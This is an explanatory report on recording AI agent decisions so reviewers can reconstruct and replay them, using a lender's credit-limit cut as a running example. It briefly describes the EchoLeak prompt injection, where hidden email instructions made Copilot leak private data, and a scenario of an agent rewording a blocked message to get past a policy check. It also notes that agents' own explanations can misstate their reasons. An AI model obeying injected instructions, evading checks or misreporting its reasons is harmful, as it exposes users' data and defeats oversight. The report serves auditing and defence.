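# Logging AI decisions so that their reasons can be reconstructed later

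## Why the reasons for a decision can disappear

Decision logging means keeping records of an automated system's decisions so that people can later work out what it did and why. Software has written logs for decades, mainly to help engineers find faults. More people need these records now that organisations hand decisions to AI agents, which are systems, usually built on a large language model, that carry out tasks by calling software tools and acting on the results. Banks let AI tools score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, as the payments news site PYMNTS reported in *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). Explaining such a decision later depends on which evidence survived, and acting on the decision can destroy some of that evidence.

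Suppose a lender's AI agent cuts a credit card's limit from $10,000 to $2,500 while the balance is $2,000. Utilisation, the share of the limit in use, rises from 20 percent (2,000 ÷ 10,000) to 80 percent (2,000 ÷ 2,500). Three months later, with the balance unchanged, a reviewer opens the live account, sees 80 percent utilisation, and takes that as the reason for the cut, although the cut caused it.

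The case is invented, but its numbers are ordinary for the United States. The average limit on a general-purpose card was $8,400 at the end of 2024, and cardholders used 23 percent of their credit on such cards in 2023, according to *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025), a report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending. Issuers can lower a limit without the customer's consent. The CFPB's *New report explores the impact of credit card line decreases on consumers* covers older data from the Great Recession and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The median cut then removed about 75 percent of the credit on the card, the same proportion as in the example, and median utilisation among customers with the best credit scores rose from 37 to 78 percent. In the last quarter of 2025, large banks lowered the limits on 1.48 percent of card accounts,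 including cuts that customers asked for, according to FRED's *Large Bank Consumer Credit Card Balances*.

Mistaking 20 percent utilisation for 80 percent changes the likely explanation for a limit cut. *Credit Line Management*, published by the CBA, a trade association of US banks, explains that limit changes are more common for customers with very high or very low utilisation. Lenders cut heavy users' limits to stop them from getting over-extended, and cut the limits of people who barely use their cards to reduce their own future exposure. At 20 percent, which is close to the national average, neither explanation is obvious, and the real reason may have nothing to do with utilisation. About 67 percent of the people whose limits fell in the CFPB data showed no recent card delinquency. The lender may have reacted to some other change in their credit profile, to its own account data, or to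 a shift in its appetite for risk, and credit reports do not show whether the customer's risk or the lender's internal decision-making drove the cut. Credit scores also tend to fall when utilisation rises, so the reviewer may also find a lower score that the cut itself helped to produce.

A reviewer would depend less on records with an older kind of system, such as a conventional credit scorecard. The scorecard adds up points by a fixed formula, so anyone who has the formula and the original inputs can repeat the calculation. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, lists three assumptions behind the existing rules for overseeing algorithms: someone has written down the logic of a decision, the system's state is the firm's own books, and an approved version does the same thing on the same inputs until the firm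 changes it. Agents break all three assumptions because they supply a free-text rationale in place of written logic, carry memories from one session to the next, and may answer differently when the inputs are identical. The vendor of the underlying model may also update it without telling the firm. The survey is about trading, but the same problems apply to agents used elsewhere.

### Terms

A *log* is a time-ordered record that a system writes automatically as events happen. For example, it might record that the agent requested the balance at 09:14 and called the tool that changes limits at 09:15. A *trace* is the linked records of all the steps an agent took in one task. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) describes how vendors structure traces quite differently. Amazon's Bedrock service attaches a trace of the steps to each response, while Anthropic's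 format for tool use leaves the tool calls inside the message history, where a reader has to find them. A *decision record* is everything stored about one decision, including the inputs, the system version, the output and any human involvement. It can draw on several logs and include things no log contains, such as a manager's written approval.

*Provenance* is the record of where a piece of data or a decision came from and what later depended on it. In the credit example, a provenance link would tie the 80 percent to the new limit and the new limit to the agent's action, so the reviewer would see which came first. A reviewer can follow such links in both directions. Ren and colleagues describe a fictional trading agent that reads a doctored headline on day 1, stores the belief that a company's outlook is good, and buys its shares on days 3 and 5. After a loss on day 9, a reviewer traces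 the decision back to the headline, then traces forward to find the two purchases that relied on it, which do not include an unrelated bond trade.

A *retention period* is how long an organisation keeps a record before deleting it. *Reconstruction* means working out from records what information a system had, what it did and why. Ren and colleagues' test is whether a reviewer can use the records alone to recover a single decision with its inputs, the context the agent retrieved, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention. The *provider* is the organisation that makes an AI system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. If the lender bought its agent from a software company, the lender is the deployer and the software company is the provider, and each may hold records that the other lacks.

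The phrase *logging policy* has two meanings, which causes confusion in literature searches. In ordinary business use, and in this report, it means the rules for what a system records and in what detail, who may read the records, and how long they are kept. In machine learning, it often means the decision rule in use when the data was collected. For example, researchers who want to estimate how a new rule for setting credit limits would have performed on last year's customers need to know how last year's rule, which they call the logging policy, set limits. In this report, that rule is called the *data-collecting policy*.

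### Three questions a reviewer may ask

To find out what a system did, a reviewer needs a record of each action and its details. The entry "limit tool called" shows that the agent acted on the account but not that the limit went from $10,000 to $2,500. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage, the fraction of relevant actions that appear in the record, separately from fidelity, the fraction of necessary fields that a reviewer can recover for each action. A log can have high coverage but low fidelity. It can also omit the steps that led to the final action. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the message, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent got around a rule.

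The system's inputs are harder to establish, because they are usually stored in another database and keep changing after the decision. The reviewer needs a copy of them as they were at the time, or a reliable pointer to the right version. For the credit cut, storing two numbers, the $2,000 and the $10,000, would have prevented the mistake, but they would not have been a full record of what the agent had. It also had its instructions, any documents it retrieved, and perhaps a note about this customer that it had written to its own memory weeks before. It also had what the model learned in training, which even a correct version number does not fully establish. Ren and colleagues cite tests in which the knowledge of 2026 models ended three to six months earlier than their vendors stated.

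Even a complete set of inputs doesn't show why the agent chose this action over another. *DNative-Twin* (2026), which proposes storing agent decisions as graphs, starts from the observation that two agents can reach the same output through different reasoning. For example, the log entry would be the same whether an agent cut a customer's credit limit because the customer had missed a payment on another loan or because the lender was reducing its exposure everywhere.

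*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton's observation that every "why" question contains an implicit "rather than". This makes a log harder to design, because the contrast varies with the person asking. One reviewer may ask why the agent cut the limit rather than leaving it alone, another why it chose $2,500 rather than $5,000, and a third why it chose this customer rather than another with the same balance. To answer the second question, the reviewer needs to know whether the agent considered $5,000. To answer the third, the reviewer needs records of the other customer's account.

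Ordinary logs rarely record the alternatives to a proposed action. *Brain API* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents, checks a typical admission log against six auditor's questions. A checker writes this kind of log when it receives one proposed action and accepts or rejects it. An auditor could answer only two of the six questions from the log. Of the other four, two concern alternatives, one concerns which of several capabilities the system chose, and one concerns whether a reader can reproduce the decision from the record. An auditor could answer all six from the paper's own record format, which is unsurprising because the same people wrote the questions and the format. The result for the ordinary log is more persuasive, because a checker that only ever receives one proposal has no alternatives to record.

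A reviewer can also look for reasons by experiment. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests search agents by deleting one of the ten documents the agent saw at some step, replaying the task from that step with everything earlier held fixed, and attributing any change to the missing document. The lender could likewise remove the utilisation figure from its agent's inputs and check whether the agent still cuts the limit. This method requires the full log up to that step and an agent that behaves the same way when rerun on the same inputs, which many do not. Ren and colleagues report a study that reran financial agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times, in which the leading models were between 50 and 96 percent repeatable. At the lower end of that range, a single changed outcome could easily be chance. The reviewer would have to replay the case many times, and would then learn how the agent tends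 to behave with and without the figure, but not necessarily what caused the original decision.

Ren and colleagues treat an agent's written explanation of its own decision as a claim to test, because such explanations can misstate why the agent acted.

The available surveys of how much of this evidence existing systems keep are rough, but none is encouraging. Ren and colleagues searched the trading-agent literature for five elements: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, a link from each order to its intent, the model version and configuration, and human intervention. No study recorded more than three. Solozobov checked six vendors' trace formats and found that the only gap that did not depend on the vendor was the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. This was a small pilot in which one person classified one worked example per format. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*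 (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found that 10 provide detailed action traces with visible reasoning and 6 show summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. It used only public information, so some companies may keep fuller logs in private.

These findings seem to conflict about reasoning text, which is one of the things trading studies record most often. The difference is probably that researchers run their own agents and can save whatever the model prints, whereas a deployer gets only what the vendor chooses to expose.

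### Who reviews, and when

Engineers are usually the first to investigate a decision, within minutes or days, because an alert or a failed job prompts them to check the logs while the system is still much as it was. The person affected may notice just as early, for example when a shop declines their card. But the CFPB notes that people can lose credit without warning or later explanation, and customers normally can't see the lender's records.

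Internal auditors and compliance staff tend to review decisions later, on a regular cycle or after a complaint. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes two such reviews. In one, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the complaint reaches the risk team months afterwards. In the other, a hospital's patient safety office notices delayed follow-up care several months after doctors began using an AI tool to draft their notes. Both teams need to know which model version and prompt template were in use at the time, but that information is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads. The scenarios are invented, so the delays are only illustrative.

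Regulators often come later still, and may want to compare many agents or several firms at once. Courts tend to come last, sometimes by years. Those who come later often have the hardest question to answer. An engineer mostly wants to know what the system did in order to fix it, while a judge in a discrimination case has to ask why the lender treated this customer differently from another. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. A log kept only that long would serve the engineer well, but the lender could delete it before the case reaches a judge.

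### How reasons are lost

The lender can lose the reasons for its credit cut in five ways. First, it may never record them, because the log has no field for the utilisation that the agent read or the approval that a manager gave. Nian and colleagues prove that when a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, nobody can tell from the record whether the system followed the rule, however many events the record contains. Second, the lender's database may overwrite the reasons if it stores only the current limit, so that $2,500 replaces $10,000. Third, the agent may discard them when it drops earlier material from its working context or revises its memory. Ren and colleagues found no trading agent designed to record which later decisions relied on which stored belief. Fourth, the lender may delete them when the retention period ends, sometimes because privacy rules require it.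 Fifth, the lender may keep a misleading record. The 80 percent figure is accurate, up to date and easy to find, but it suggests the wrong reason. An explanation that the agent composed after the fact or an entry that somebody has edited can also mislead. Misleading records are probably the hardest of the five problems to catch, because there is no blank field to alert a reviewer that something is missing.

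## What must be recorded to explain or re-run a decision

The lender has to decide what its decision records will contain before the agent starts work, because it can't later retrieve information that nobody recorded. A reviewer can read a record to explain the decision, or use it to replay the decision, which means running it again with the same inputs and system version. Replay needs a fuller record, because settings that nobody would mention in an explanation can still change the output.

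### What goes into the record

The record starts with what the model received, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, any documents the agent retrieved, and any notes from its memory. The agent's scaffolding, the ordinary code around the model, joins these pieces into one text before each call and may shorten or reorder them, so storing only the separate pieces may not show what the model received. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a test harness for auditing agents that solves this by saving the complete context before every model call and the exact request sent to the provider. The harness also saves the tool definitions, changes to files, and the history of each memory from its selection to any later edit.

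The log should keep a copy of each retrieved document, because a link would take the reviewer to the current version. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, would reveal that a document had changed. But as Khatchadourian points out in *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a reviewer without the original content couldn't use the hash to explain the change.

For each tool call, the record needs the tool's name, the values the agent passed to it, the result and any error. If a call fails and the agent tries again, the record should include both attempts, because the later success can hide the earlier failure. The record also needs the tool's state before and after the call. For example, the values passed to a tool that changes a limit would not include the old limit.

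Khatchadourian's logs record some outputs and settings incorrectly. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in the model's text, it filled in the last option on the list, such as "investigate", and the logs do not distinguish these defaults from real answers. The logs also give a temperature of zero for runs on Claude models, although the requests left that setting out. A good record therefore includes the model's raw text, the decision the software read from it, and the settings actually sent to the provider. It also includes both the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported, as *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* does, because a requested name may not always lead to the same underlying model.

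The reasoning trace may be the only record of alternatives such as a $5,000 limit, although reasoning traces are not always accurate. An agent's trace should include how the agent divided its goal into steps, which plans it rejected, and how the retrieved information influenced its choice.

Most of a good record doesn't have to depend on the agent's own account. Ren and colleagues give a full record of one share purchase by their fictional trading agent. It contains the headline, the belief that the agent stored, the model version and settings, the check against a 3,000-share limit, the desk head's approval, the broker's confirmation and the result of a replay. Only the rationale and the stated confidence of 90 percent rest on the agent's account. The outside record matters in this example because the agent believes it holds 3,000 shares, but the broker filled only 800 of the last 1,000 ordered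 and counts 2,800.

### Which causes each item can reveal

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, work backwards from the possible causes of an incident to the records that would expose them. They borrow the approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes. They group the causes of agent incidents under three headings:

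- *System factors* come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding.
- *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page with malicious text.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

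They also distinguish three classes of information. Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of the model and of each scaffolding component. System documentation and access covers design documents, change logs, configurations and the ability to run the model. Tool information covers what each tool does, its version, its state and its errors.

In their mapping, user prompts, outside information and everything in the tool class can reveal contextual factors. Scaffolding logs, system documents and change logs can reveal system factors. Only a few items bear on all three kinds of cause: reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, system configurations, access to the model, and metadata such as timestamps. System configurations and model access mainly help with replay. The mapping looks too strict in places. For example, it does not list outside information as evidence of cognitive errors,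 but a reviewer who suspects that the credit agent overlooked a missed payment needs the credit report as well as the agent's reasoning.

Ezell and colleagues also separate what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep and share only if an investigator asks. The report would contain redacted logs, the exact model and system version, settings such as temperature, links to public documentation, and a basic description of each tool. The company would keep the complete logs, training details, change logs, and the specifics of each tool interaction, including how the agent gained access and the tool's state before, during and after use. This split protects personal data and trade secrets, but the public report alone will often lack the detail needed to identify the cause.

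EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information without the user doing anything. The public advisories describe this sequence but don't explain why it worked. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These explanations suggest different fixes. To determine which is right, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning trace. To judge whether Microsoft's patch was adequate, they would also need the documents and change logs for Copilot's defences.

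### Delegation, oversight and repair

A record can cover the system thoroughly and still omit how people worked with it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what, from weak oversight, or from misunderstandings that nobody repairs. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. According to the paper, ordinary system logs do not satisfy that article when people and AI share a high-risk task. It proposes that logs also record:

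- transfers of authority between people and the system
- the system's declared role beside the role it played in practice
- the points at which a person checked the work
- attempts to correct a misunderstanding
- signs of whether the person and the system shared the same understanding
- who owned the final decision.

Suppose the lender's rules say that the agent recommends cuts to credit limits and a manager decides. If the manager approves 200 cuts in ten minutes, the agent is in effect deciding. A log of the agent's inputs and tool calls would look the same if the manager had studied every case.

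For certain high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires logs to identify the people who checked a result. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up Langfuse, an open-source logging tool, partly to comply with Article 12 of the Act. Developers could use the tool to trace what happened inside the AI workflow, but the company's logs identified only the customer organisation, not the person who had checked a result. To add that detail, the company would have to change how it handles logins and logging, and it might run into privacy problems.

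The legal argument is weaker. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) accepts that a bare log may meet part of the recording duty, and finds a better basis for richer records in Article 14, which requires effective human oversight. If the question in dispute can't be answered from a record, the record can't show that effective oversight of that decision was possible. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) also treats logging and oversight as separate duties. The Act's wording also suggests this, because its special rule about naming the people who verify results would be unnecessary if the general logging duty already covered them. Neither duty applies yet. Under a 2026 amendment, both start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing EU safety law.

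Some of the proposed entries are easy to produce whatever the law requires. *Agentic process evidence* quotes a security standard from the non-profit OWASP that already calls for logs of security-critical actions to include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. Other entries require someone to judge whether an exchange counts as a repair, or whether the system's real role differed from its declared one. It is probably safer to keep the raw messages and let the reviewer decide.

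The paper's evidence is also thin. It relies on an invented hiring workflow and on *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong advice from its chatbot. These examples show that such failures can occur, but not how often an ordinary log would have missed the cause.

### A complete record of the credit-limit cut

The table fills in a record for the credit-limit example. The details are invented.

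| Item | What the record holds | Question that becomes hard to answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Version 14, including the rule "never set a limit below 125% of the balance" | Why did the agent stop at $2,500? |
| Request | The overnight risk check asks for a review after an alert from a credit bureau | Why did the agent review this customer rather than another? |
| Retrieved documents | Full text of that day's credit report, with a missed car-loan payment, and version 7 of the lending policy | Did the agent know about the missed payment, and what did the policy tell it to do? |
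| Memory | A note from six weeks earlier that the customer had asked about delaying a payment | Did an earlier conversation affect the decision? |
| Tool calls and results | At 09:14 the balance tool returns $2,000; at 09:15 the limit tool receives $2,500 and confirms the change | What did the agent look up, and what did it do? |
| Tool state | Before: limit $10,000, utilisation 20%. After: limit $2,500, utilisation 80% | Was utilisation already high before the cut? |
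| Reasoning trace | The agent considers $5,000 and rejects it because the policy calls for the lowest permitted limit | Why did it choose $2,500 rather than $5,000? |
| Output | The model's raw text, the software's reading of it, and the letter to the customer | Did the lender do what the model wrote, and did it tell the customer the same thing? |
| Versions | The model name requested, the name reported, and the version of the scaffolding | Which system would a replay need? |
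| Sampling settings | Temperature zero and no random seed, as sent to the provider | Could a different answer on replay be down to chance? |
| Human involvement | The manager's identity, the time of approval and what was on the screen | Who made the decision, and what did they know? |

Some questions about a decision can be answered from more than one source. For example, the 125 percent rule explains the figure of $2,500 (1.25 × $2,000) even if the reasoning trace is missing. But only the manager's entry in the record shows that a person took part.

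With all eleven items, a reviewer could give a good explanation: the customer missed a car-loan payment, the policy called for the lowest permitted limit, and the system prompt set that limit at $2,500. This is still an inference from what the agent was given and what it wrote. To test it, the lender could rerun the decision without the missed payment.

### Why the same prompt can give different text

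That test is harder with an agent that varies between identical runs, as many do. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every candidate for the next token. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring candidate, so identical prompts should produce identical text.

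In practice, running a model again on the same input may not give the same scores, because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a machine kept only three digits and added 0.4 to 100 three times, it would round back to 100 each time. If it added the three 0.4s first, it would get 1.2, and the total would round to 101. A model's scores come from very long sums, which graphics processors split into parts and work on at the same time.

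How a processor divides a sum depends on the batch, the group of requests that the server handles together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four numbers. When the batch contains one request, the processor may split the work between two units and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). When it contains four, each unit may add a whole row in order, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The lender's prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other customers are using the server. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference may change which one ranks higher.

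In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab attributed variation in a model's output for the same prompt primarily to changing server load, according to a passage from its post quoted by Willison (2025). Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel calculations finish. The same prompt produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), an article by a vendor of code-editing models. Thinking Machines then rewrote the kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, to add numbers in the same order however many requests the server processes in a batch. With the new kernels, 1,000 runs gave identical output. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the resulting slowdown at about 61.5 percent, and reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, later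 reduced it to about 34 percent.

A single changed token can alter everything after it, because the model generates each token from the text so far. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again on a busy server. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs soon had little in common.

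Gond and colleagues also found that batch-independent kernels slow down every request on a shared server. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed repeatable output, the server's total speed dropped from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates all text the fast way, then rechecks only the requests that need repeatable output. It checks them in blocks of a fixed size and, if it finds a difference, goes back to the last matching token. Zhao and colleagues keep most of the fast kernels and pad every batch to the same size while the model generates text. In one test, a single step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds on a standard server, 88.4 with batch-independent kernels and 32.6 with padding.

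These methods work only while the rest of the system stays the same. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical text when the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), settings, hardware and software are the same, but not across different hardware or kernel versions. *Vosti* (2026) adds that even perfect kernels don't help if the server's scheduler or cache gives them different input. A lender that rents a model over the internet normally controls none of this, and it can't record which other requests shared its batch.

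Different wording often leads to the same decision. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) ran 32 invented financial cases repeatedly at the tightest settings each system allowed. A small Llama model on a local machine never changed its verdict on any case in 320 runs. A dated release of Claude Haiku on the provider's servers departed from its usual verdict once in 320 runs, and Claude Opus 5 did so once in 960. Han acknowledges that single deviations are too few to support an error rate. In its one deviation, Opus 5 referred a clear credit approval for further review and gave a plausible reason, a single late payment. A reviewer who got that answer on replay would have no obvious sign that it was unusual.

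### When the provider changes or retires the model

Model updates can change far more decisions than batching does. Han ran the same 32 cases on four releases of Claude Opus that spanned 185 days. The first two releases agreed on every case. Agreement with the original verdicts then fell to 29 of the 32 cases (90.6 percent), and every changed verdict was more cautious, for example "hold" instead of "buy". The third and fourth releases changed different cases, so a lender couldn't use the overall rate to work out which past decisions to recheck. Claude Opus 5 also no longer accepts requests that set the temperature, so a lender couldn't repeat that part of an earlier configuration.

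The problem also occurs in simpler models. Han trained a simple statistical credit model, then retrained it on more data with the same code and thresholds. The two versions were almost equally good at ranking applicants by risk, and each always produced the same output for the same input, but their decisions differed on 23 of 1,937 applications. One applicant scored 0.5580 on the old version, above the denial threshold of 0.55, and 0.5488 on the new one, which meant a referral instead. The preserved old version reproduced the denial exactly. A reviewer with only the new version could not reproduce it, and the new version's explanation would not account for it.

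The lender's own rules can also change. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what business agents may do, distinguishes re-execution from historical replay. Re-execution runs the current system on saved inputs and shows what it would decide now. Historical replay applies the policy version and timing rules that governed the original request, so it is the relevant method for an old decision.

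Han expresses the accumulated damage to replay as

M = Σ μⱼ(1 − πⱼ)

where μⱼ is how much change j matters to the decision, and πⱼ is 1 if somebody preserved the state that replay needs and 0 if nobody did. A change adds nothing to M if it is irrelevant or if the old state survives. On this account, the passing of time does no harm in itself. A decision from last year may be easy to replay, while one from last week may be impossible if the provider replaced the model yesterday.

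Replay is hardest after a model is retired, because customers can no longer send it requests. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This keeps replay possible in principle, but it doesn't give a lender access to a retired model, and a faithful replay would also need the old serving software and tools. Ezell and colleagues propose secure access programmes in which investigators of serious incidents could use the original model version and runtime environment, either on the developer's premises or through a special interface. A lender has more control if it runs a model with publicly downloadable weights, because it can keep its own copy.

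### What a successful replay shows

The result of a replay depends on what the lender holds fixed. If the agent calls live tools, it will retrieve the account's current utilisation of 80 percent, rather than the original 20 percent in the saved tool responses. Even when the lender supplies those responses, the agent may make a call it did not make the first time, for which no response was saved. Khatchadourian therefore recommends deciding in advance how to handle such calls.

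The result also depends on what the reviewer compares. In one set of Khatchadourian's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 handled each of 50 invented data problems three times. It reached the same decision all three times in 84 percent of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26 percent. Ren and colleagues' range of 50 to 96 percent for leading models comes from this study, but the study's own tables are a better guide. They show hosted models repeating their decision on every run in 64 to 94 percent of cases. Such figures also fall as the number of runs grows. An agent that gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time has about a 73 percent chance of giving the same answer in all three of three runs (0.9³ + 0.1³), but only about a 43 percent chance of doing so in all eight of eight runs.

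Newer models repeat their decisions more reliably than the steps that lead to them. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026 on 100 invented financial cases, with three runs each. On average, 95 and 94 percent of runs, respectively, matched the most common decision for the case. Only 52 and 45 percent matched the most common full path, which includes every tool call, its inputs and its results. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 escalated the problem to a person on all three runs, but the evidence it found differed. On the first run it searched for earlier fixes and found nothing. On the other two it worded the search differently and found a summary of 50 similar cases. A replay of the credit decision could similarly end at $2,500 even if the agent consulted different evidence.

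A matching replay does not prove that the record is complete, either. Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* also took 48 runs that had repeated perfectly and deleted either the first tool call or all the tool calls from every record. The records still agreed perfectly because they all had the same gap. A check for required tool names caught the deletions in 24 of the 48 runs. Comparison with a separate record, written as each tool finished, caught them in all 48. The lender could likewise compare the agent's log with the card system's own history.

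A successful replay shows that the recorded inputs and the preserved system are enough to produce the decision, which makes controlled experiments possible. Han changed one factor at a time for the applicant whom the old credit model had denied. Each of three changes lowered the score below the threshold and turned the denial into a referral, as expected from the stated reasons. This is much better evidence than a written explanation, though it comes from a simple model that always gives the same output for the same input.

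A decision can be perfectly repeatable without being sensible. In another of Han's tests, a small Llama model at temperature zero reproduced its complete record for all 32 real credit applications. It had approved all of them, including 12 that the statistical model had denied.

Replay also covers only the machine's part of the decision. The lender can ask the manager to review the credit-limit case again, but three months later the manager may already know what happened to the account.

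## How acting on a decision changes the evidence for it

When the lender acts on its agent's decision, it changes the account that a reviewer will later examine. A good decision record can preserve the inputs as they were before the change. Acting on the decision also changes what the customer does next, so no log can record what would have happened at the old limit. The lender can only estimate that outcome, and the estimate depends on records of how the system chose.

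### Inputs that change after the decision

Recommendation systems had this problem years before language-model agents did. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that learns which option works best in which situation. On the MSN homepage, it chose the news story for the most prominent slot. For each visitor, it received a context (such as age, location and topics previously clicked on), took an action (showing a story) and later received a reward (a click or no click). It learned from these records which stories to show to whom.

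The team lists several ways such records go wrong. A log may store a reference to a database entry instead of the entry's contents, and a separate program may update the entry before anyone reads the log. In the credit example, a reviewer who followed a reference to the account would find the updated figure of 80 percent utilisation. The recorded action can also be wrong. MSN's editors sometimes override the system's choice by locking a story in place, for instance when news is breaking. Typical systems log only the story that appeared, so a reader would attribute the editors' decision to the algorithm.

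The Decision Service avoids both errors by writing its record at the moment of decision, before other programs can interfere. Each record has a unique key and contains the context, the action and the propensity, which is the probability with which the service chose that action. When the reward arrives, often through a different system, the service uses the key to match it to the decision. It waits equally long for the reward after every action, ten minutes at MSN, because stories that attract fast clicks would otherwise look better than they are.

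The service needs propensities because it chooses partly at random. At MSN it usually showed the story it currently ranked highest, but 33 percent of the time it picked any story with equal probability. With ten stories to choose from, the top-ranked story would have a propensity of about 70 percent and each of the others about 3 percent.

Random choices normally can't be replayed, so the service uses a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a starting value, called a seed, into numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same numbers. The service makes a new seed for each decision from the decision's key and the application's identifier. It also records which version of the decision rule was in use, so an engineer can repeat both the random draw and the calculation. Because it records the order in which it learned from past events, engineers can rebuild each version of the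 rule. Engineers found faults by rerunning a period offline and looking for the point where the results diverged from the live system's. This sometimes revealed missing data, and once helped them find a bug in the learning software.

In a two-week test, the service raised the click rate on one segment of the homepage by more than 25 percent over the editors' ordering, and by 5.3 percent on a segment with ten times the traffic. To measure the harm from bad records, Agarwal and colleagues took a day of MSN data, trained on 80 percent of it and tested on the rest. With correct records, the performance they estimated in training was always within 5 percent of the performance in testing. When they repeated this with a fault deliberately added to the training data, the gap was much larger.

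| Fault | How the team simulated it | Gap between training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Input changed later | Replaced browsing history with default values in 20% of records | 1.2 times |
| Uneven delay in rewards | Moved the clicks on two popular stories ahead of the rest | 1.3 times |
| Input deleted | Removed visitors' demographic details | 2.4 times |
| Override logged as the system's choice | Changed the action in 10% of records | 3.0 times |
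| Decision stored among the inputs | Added a field marking the chosen action | 8.7 times |

The worst fault let the decision leak into the inputs, so the system learned to rely on a field that wouldn't exist until after the decision was made. The reviewer who blames the credit cut on 80 percent utilisation makes the same mistake, because the cut itself raised utilisation to that level. The exact factors depend on one website's data and on how heavily the team corrupted it, so they can't be applied to lending. But the team had seen all of these data-collection errors in real systems.

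### How to keep the old values

The simplest protection is a snapshot, a copy of the relevant values at the moment of decision. It works well, but only for values that somebody thought to copy. For example, a snapshot of the balance and the limit won't show a reviewer how many times the lender had changed the customer's limit before.

In an append-only event history, the software adds entries but never edits or removes them, and it works out the current state by going through them in order. Engineers call this event sourcing. The history of a credit card might read: the lender opens the account with a $10,000 limit, purchases bring the balance to $2,000, and the agent sets the limit to $2,500. A reviewer who stops after the purchases gets 20 percent utilisation, and including the agent's change raises it to 80 percent.

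Several recent agent frameworks work this way. *L3M* (2026) describes one that numbers every record, timestamps it to the millisecond and computes everything the model sees from the log. To rewind a session, the software runs the same computation on fewer records. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes another that also links each claim an agent makes to the evidence for it, and lets a user branch off from an earlier point and compare the results. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a toolkit for coding agents in which saving an event took less than a millisecond and recovering from a crash took less than 20 milliseconds, both negligible beside the time a model needs to respond. OpenHands also keeps some settings, including its policy on when to ask for confirmation, in fields that it can overwrite. A reviewer who wants to know whether the agent needed approval on a given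 day would need to check that changes to these settings are logged too.

Engineers often call this recalculation "replay" too, but it recovers the agent's earlier state from the model's saved answers, without running the decision again. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) contrasts agents with Temporal, a system for running long business processes. Temporal can repeat its past steps exactly because the code directing them is deterministic.

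An event history can still mislead when the lender learns something late. Suppose the credit report that led to the cut was wrong, and the customer had paid the February instalment on the car loan. The credit bureau sends a correction in April. If the lender overwrites its February entry with the correction, a reviewer in June will find no missed payment and may conclude that the agent made it up.

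A two-time database, which specialists call bitemporal, prevents this by storing two dates for each fact: when it was true, and when the database recorded it. With invented dates, the lender's entries might look like this:

| Fact | When it was true | When the lender recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is $10,000 | From the opening of the account until 09:15 on 3 March | When the account opened |
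| The customer missed a car-loan payment | February | 2 March |
| The limit is $2,500 | From 09:15 on 3 March | 09:15 on 3 March |
| The customer made the car-loan payment on time | February | 20 April, replacing the entry of 2 March |

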